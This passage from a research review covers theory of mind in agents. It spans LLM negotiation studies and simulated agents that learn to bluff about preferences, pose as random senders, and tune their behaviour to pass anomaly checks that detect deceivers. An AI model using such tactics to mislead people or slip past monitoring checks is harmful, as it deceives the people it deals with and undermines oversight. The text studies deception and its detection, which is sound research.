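3. Simulate up to four more turns after each reply, with another model as the partner.
4. Have a language model score how far each side achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and average the two scores.
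5. Keep the hypotheses and replies that average at least 9, or the best pair if none does, and train the model to produce them.

They tested the agents on 90 scenarios from Sotopia, a collection of role-played social situations. Each agent talked to a copy of itself, and GPT-5 mini judged the conversations. The table gives average goal scores out of 10.

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
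|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.25 | 7.26 | 6.11 |
| Untrained, prompted to write hypotheses | 5.93 | 7.30 | 6.67 |
| Trained on replies only | 6.60 | 7.43 | 6.88 |
| Trained on hypotheses only | 6.69 | 7.46 | 6.46 |
| Trained on both | 6.84 | 7.67 | 7.48 |

Training on successful replies alone also improved the models, so the untrained models are a weak comparison. Adding the hypotheses raised the score by a further 0.24 to 0.60 points. Scores varied by about 0.13 between runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain on their own, but all three models gained between 0.62 and 0.83 points on the 14 hardest scenarios. Hwang and colleagues did not test agents that wrote an equally long plan without considering the partner, so some of the benefit may come from planning.

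The agents also did better when both sides were trained than when only one was. Hwang and colleagues paired each trained agent with untrained partners of four sizes and compared its own goal scores with those of untrained agents that wrote hypotheses. The trained 7B agent scored higher with three of the partners and about the same with the fourth. The 3B agent scored higher with two and lower with two. The benefit of training both sides is unsurprising, since the training selected conversations that went well for both.

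### Useful hypotheses and accurate ones

These gains are compatible with the failures in Li and colleagues' negotiations because the two studies measure different things. Hwang and colleagues call a hypothesis useful if it helps the agent reason about its partner and reach its goals, and they explicitly do not try to recover the partner's true mental state. Even a wrong hypothesis can help in this way. For example, if Ana wrongly suspects that Ben is worried about the start date and asks him, he may tell her that he wants her in the office.

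The scoring also differs. A judge may well rate a friendly conversation highly if it ends in agreement. Nearly all of Li and colleagues' negotiations ended that way, and only the point tables showed that a fifth of the value was missing. Running Hwang and colleagues' agents in those negotiations would show whether the agents' hypotheses also help them recover hidden value.

Training a model to form hypotheses about its counterpart seems to help when points and prices determine the score. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to infer what its counterpart wants, act, and then anticipate the reply. In every negotiation they tried, this worked better than training on actions alone. Skill at predicting the counterpart's next action was associated with better outcomes, but skill at inferring its preferences was not.

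Accurate knowledge of a partner's priorities does not always help an agent negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents negotiating over a car a ranked summary of the other side's true preferences. The agents recognised these priorities early in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the summary, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one, because sellers often used it to accommodate the buyer. Requiring agents to name something to demand in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

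An intermediary can use information about hidden priorities to help both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a language model interviewed each party confidentially after they had reached an initial agreement. The results suggest that the model can create value the parties miss on their own.

The way an agent estimates others' priorities can matter more than the average accuracy of its estimates. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4.1 agents negotiate over a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. The table compares methods of estimating the other agents' priorities, with 500 negotiations per method and all six agents using the same method. The error is the average squared error of the leading party's estimates.

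| Method | Error | Negotiations in which all six agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | – | 37% |
| The language model guesses the scores | 163 | 32% |
| Bayes' rule, using offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Bayes' rule, using offers and statements | 159 | 62% |

The language model's guesses were more accurate on average than the estimates based only on offers, but they led to far fewer agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their combined method did well because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties. That can't explain the success of the method using offers alone, whose errors were the most uneven. Another possible reason is that Bayes' rule carries evidence forward from round to round, while a model that guesses afresh each round can give a different answer without new evidence.

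The combined method assumes that the parties are broadly truthful about their priorities, so a party that misrepresents its own could steer the others' estimates.

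## Modelling a possible deceiver

A party can misrepresent its priorities more effectively if it knows how the other side will interpret its actions. Nitay Alon and colleagues study this with self-interested simulated agents. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) summarises three findings: theory of mind lets agents manipulate one another, too much of it makes them act as if paranoid, and an agent can deter a manipulator it does not understand.

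The agents are finitely nested interactive POMDPs, as in the tiger problem. Alon and colleagues number the orders of reasoning from −1, so their level −1 is ToM-0 here, their level 0 is ToM-1, and so on.

### A buyer who hides his tastes

The first game comes from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). Ben walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. Ana sees which fruit he chose and how far away each one was, but not how much he likes them. She then sets a price for each fruit, and Ben has to buy one. Ben's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

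- Ben's payoff: (value of the first fruit − distance) + (value of the second fruit − price)
- Ana's payoff: the price of the fruit he buys

Suppose Ben values an orange at 10 and an apple at 0, and the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away. Alon and colleagues report prices and measures of information but not total payoffs, so the payoffs below are worked out from the rules of the game. They assume that Ben never chooses at random, that Ana initially knows nothing about his tastes, and that she sets the prices with the highest expected revenue.

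| Ben | Ana | His first fruit | Price of an orange | Ben's payoff | Ana's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | Ignores his choice | Orange | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| ToM-0 | ToM-1 | Orange | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-1 | Apple | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-3 | Apple | 5 | 4 | 5 |

As a ToM-0 buyer, Ben treats the two choices as unrelated and walks to the orange, which gains him 1. Ana, a ToM-1 seller, reasons that he would walk 9 steps only for an orange worth at least 9 to him, so she charges just under 9. She earns 4 more than she would by ignoring his choice.

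A ToM-2 Ben expects this, so he eats the apple and loses 1. Ana takes his choice as a sign that he may like apples, and makes the orange slightly cheaper. He then buys the orange, and his total is more than double what he would have earned by choosing honestly.

In this layout, a ToM-2 Ben takes the apple whichever fruit he prefers. A ToM-3 Ana knows this, so she learns nothing from his choice and charges 5 for each fruit. Her suspicion recovers only 0.25 of the 4.25 she lost to the bluff, because she still doesn't know which fruit he prefers. The bluff also lowers their combined payoff from 11 to 9, because Ben walks to a fruit he doesn't want.

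These payoffs are for one buyer with extreme tastes. Across all the tastes Ben might have, Ana's average revenue in this layout rises only from 5 to 5.41 when she reads a ToM-0 buyer's choice. Against a ToM-2 buyer, a ToM-1 Ana averages slightly less than 5, so she would do better by ignoring the buyer's choice.

Bluffing is more subtle when the distances are less extreme. A ToM-0 buyer tends to take an apple 7 steps away if it is worth more than 7 to him, but a ToM-2 buyer takes it only if it is worth more than about 7.5. The seller then underestimates how much he likes apples and charges him less for one. A ToM-3 seller still treats the choice of the more distant fruit as strong evidence that the buyer likes it, because a bluffer would usually have taken the nearer one.

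A ToM-4 buyer has little opportunity left to deceive. It mostly behaves like a ToM-2 buyer, with small deviations when the fruits are about equally far away. Deeper reasoning brought diminishing returns here, as it did in Colored Trails.

No agent received a reward for deceiving. Alon and colleagues conclude that deception came from combining theory of mind with conflicting interests. If Ana had wanted Ben to get his favourite fruit at a low price, he would have had no reason to mislead her.

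### Overmentalising

A ToM-3 seller is right to distrust a ToM-2 buyer, but the buyer she faces may use simpler reasoning. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) defines overmentalising as attributing more complex reasoning to others than they are using. In the paper's example, a friend doesn't return a wave because he didn't see it. Someone who overmentalises may conclude that he chose to ignore it, or even that he arranged the encounter to upset them.

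They studied this in an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, Ben has one unit of money and offers Ana a share. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A ToM-0 Ben is one of two kinds:

- A random sender makes any offer with equal probability, however Ana responds.
- A threshold sender starts by offering nothing and offers more after each refusal, up to a limit. Once Ana accepts an offer, he never offers more than that.

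A ToM-1 Ana can usually tell a threshold sender from a random sender from the first offer. She refuses a threshold sender's low offers until they improve, but accepts whatever a random sender offers because refusing would not change his next offer.

A ToM-2 Ben exploits this by posing as a random sender. He opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers the bare minimum for the rest of the game. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the deception, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers of the same length. With 11 possible offers, the sequences 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 each have probability (1/11)^4 of coming from a random sender.

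A ToM-3 Ana recognises the trick and responds by refusing low offers as if her minimum were higher than it is. Some senders then offer more. Her share of the money improves, though Ben still gets more than she does.

The same reasoning fails when Ben is simple. A ToM-3 Ana took five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for a ToM-1 Ana. Her loss was more serious with the threshold sender. A ToM-3 Ana considers only ToM-2 senders and random ones, and a ToM-2 sender would have opened with a higher offer, so she decides that the threshold sender is random. She then accepts most of his low offers, which gives him no reason to raise them and keeps her from seeing the evidence that would correct her.

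To see how much Ana can lose this way, suppose a threshold sender raises his offer by 0.1 after each refusal and repeats any offer she accepts. If she holds out for 0.5, she gets nothing for five rounds and 0.5 in each of the other seven, for a total of 3.5. If she accepts 0.1 in the second round, her total is 1.1.

"Paranoia" describes only part of this. Ana is too suspicious of the random sender, but she makes nearly the opposite mistake with the threshold sender, treating someone who responds to her as if he were a random number generator. She has lost the correct hypothesis, which a simpler agent still has. In an earlier ten-round pilot, which Alon and colleagues include in an appendix, the deeper reasoner also lost money with random senders, so suspicion alone can be costly.

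A ToM-3 receiver was less suspicious when the researchers made all the strategic agents' choices much more erratic. It still mistook a random sender for a ToM-2 one, but attributed the sender's odd offers to error instead of a plan to deceive.

Alon and colleagues suggest letting the agent consider every lower order at once, each with its own probability, much as Zhu and colleagues do with a Poisson distribution. Ana would then have a hypothesis that fits the threshold sender, but she would need more computation. Another option is to reason less deeply once a partner seems harmless. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that the first step in any theory-of-mind task is to decide whether to use theory of mind and how deeply.

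The simulations show that overmentalising could produce paranoid beliefs in an agent whose only goal is to maximise its reward. The researchers propose experiments to test whether it does so in people, which the simulations don't establish.

### Noticing what one cannot explain

Ana may not be able to reason more deeply than a deceiver, but she can notice that his behaviour fits none of her models. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) adds this check to an interactive POMDP. Without the check, the ToM-2 sender in the paper's version of the ultimatum game kept 40% to 70% more than a ToM-1 receiver expected.

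After each offer, the receiver tests every kind of sender she can model:

1. She simulates many sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, it fails.
2. She simulates how much money she would have earned from that kind of sender so far. If her real total is unusually high or low, it fails.
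3. She rules out a kind of sender for the rest of the game if it fails either test.
4. If at least one kind remains, she plays as usual. If none remains, she refuses every later offer.

The first test detects the repetition that Bayes' rule missed. A random sender is as likely to produce a long run of identical low offers as any other particular sequence of the same length, but most random sequences are far less repetitive.

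Refusing everything hurts Ana too, so it is mainly useful as a threat. The ToM-2 sender knows how the tests work and can predict when they will rule him out. He still posed as a random sender, but he had to vary his offers and make some more generous. With one pair of settings, the ratio of his total earnings to hers fell by more than 40%.

A lower ratio does not necessarily mean that Ana earns more. If the sender would have earned 8 and Ana 2, but she ends the game early so that they earn 2 and 1, both the ratio and her income halve. Some settings in the experiment cut the receiver's reward by more than half. Her average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round, depending on the settings and the sender.

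Defence required a smaller sacrifice in a second game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In each of 12 rounds, Ana picks a row and Ben picks a column at the same time. Ana knows which of two versions of this game they are playing, and Ben doesn't. The table shows what Ben pays Ana.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
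| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a ToM-0 Ana picks the top row, which earns her more on average if Ben chooses at random. A ToM-1 Ben infers that this is game 1 and picks the middle column, so neither gains. A ToM-2 Ana starts with the bottom row to make him think it is game 2. He then picks the left column and loses 4 to her. The average gap between them was 7 points.

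A ToM-3 Ben sees through this and picks the right column, so Ana loses 2 whenever she picks the bottom row. Without the check, she puts his choices down to random error and carries on. With it, she compares how often he picks each column with what her model predicts:

|observed frequency − predicted probability| ≤ δ × predicted probability

If Ana expects Ben to pick a column 90% of the time and δ is 0.1, any frequency between 81% and 99% passes. Ben's choices fail, so she switches to the row with the better worst case. In game 1 that is the top row, where she can't lose anything. Ben's best reply is the middle column, and both get 0. Ana gives up only a bluff that had stopped working, whereas in the ultimatum game she gives up money that both could have shared.

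### False alarms and careful deceivers

The ultimatum game also shows that too strict a check raises false alarms about random senders. The parameter ω controls the earnings test. At ω = 0.3, the real total must fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time on any single check, and one failure rules him out for good. Ana would normally earn about 0.5 per round from him, so she loses about 4.5 units if a false alarm occurs after three rounds. In the simulations, strict settings almost ended her dealings with random senders.

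A partner who is more generous than expected can also trigger the alarm, because the earnings test rejects totals that are too high. Alon and colleagues note that a designer could make the test respond only to low totals. Wrong assumptions about how a harmless partner behaves can also cause false alarms, so an agent may act paranoid without any deep reasoning.

A deceiver can avoid the alarm by staying within the expected pattern, but this limits what he can take. A random sender gives Ana an average of 6 units over 12 rounds. By a rough calculation, a deceiver who wants to pass every check at ω = 0.3 has to give her about 5.4, or 0.45 per round. A sender who insists on keeping at least 0.5 would have almost nothing to gain, and in the simulations he took part only when the settings were lenient. A sender willing to keep as little as 0.1 adapted his offers and continued until passing the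 tests no longer benefited him. Lowering ω to 0.1 reduces false alarms but leaves more room for deception, because the required total falls to about 4.6. No single setting was best against every sender.

### Who benefits more from better theory of mind

Defenders may have an advantage because recognising hostile intent requires spotting patterns, while manipulating someone requires sustained deception that adapts to the victim, which is arguably harder. If recognition is enough to trigger a defence, improving everyone's theory of mind should help defenders more than manipulators.

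Alon's simulations support the part about recognition. The receiver detected a deceiver she couldn't understand, and a simple threat restrained him. But her theory of mind stayed at the same order and she added a statistical test, so the result is evidence for anomaly detection more than for better modelling of minds.

The evidence gives less support to the claim that manipulation is harder. One atypical choice of fruit was enough to mislead the seller, and in the ultimatum game the deceiver needed only a fairly generous opening offer followed by a string of low ones. However, these deceivers knew exactly how their victims reasoned and what their victims believed at the start, which real deceivers rarely know. A deceiver who had to learn this by trial and error would risk exposure.

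Recognising a deception also does not undo the damage. The ToM-3 seller modelled the bluff perfectly and still could not learn the buyer's tastes. When most people are honest, most of those flagged by even a good test are innocent. If 20 out of 1,000 senders are deceivers, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 18 deceivers and 98 harmless senders. If the agent then permanently stops cooperating with everyone flagged, the defence may do more harm than the deception.

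Evidence from people suggests that theory of mind helps manipulators more than their targets. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, successful lying requires theory of mind, and children who lie better also do better on theory-of-mind tasks. Yet people are generally poor at detecting deception, possibly because they assume by default that others are telling the truth. Alon and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ding and others in which teaching children theory-of-mind skills led them to deceive. These findings do not settle whether the same is true of artificial agents, whose designers can choose how trusting to make them.

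In the simulations, the agent that reasoned exactly one order deeper than the other usually had the advantage, whether it was the deceiver or the target. A fair test of the dispute, which none of these experiments provides, would improve both sides' theory of mind by the same amount in a mostly honest population and count losses from false alarms as well as from deception.
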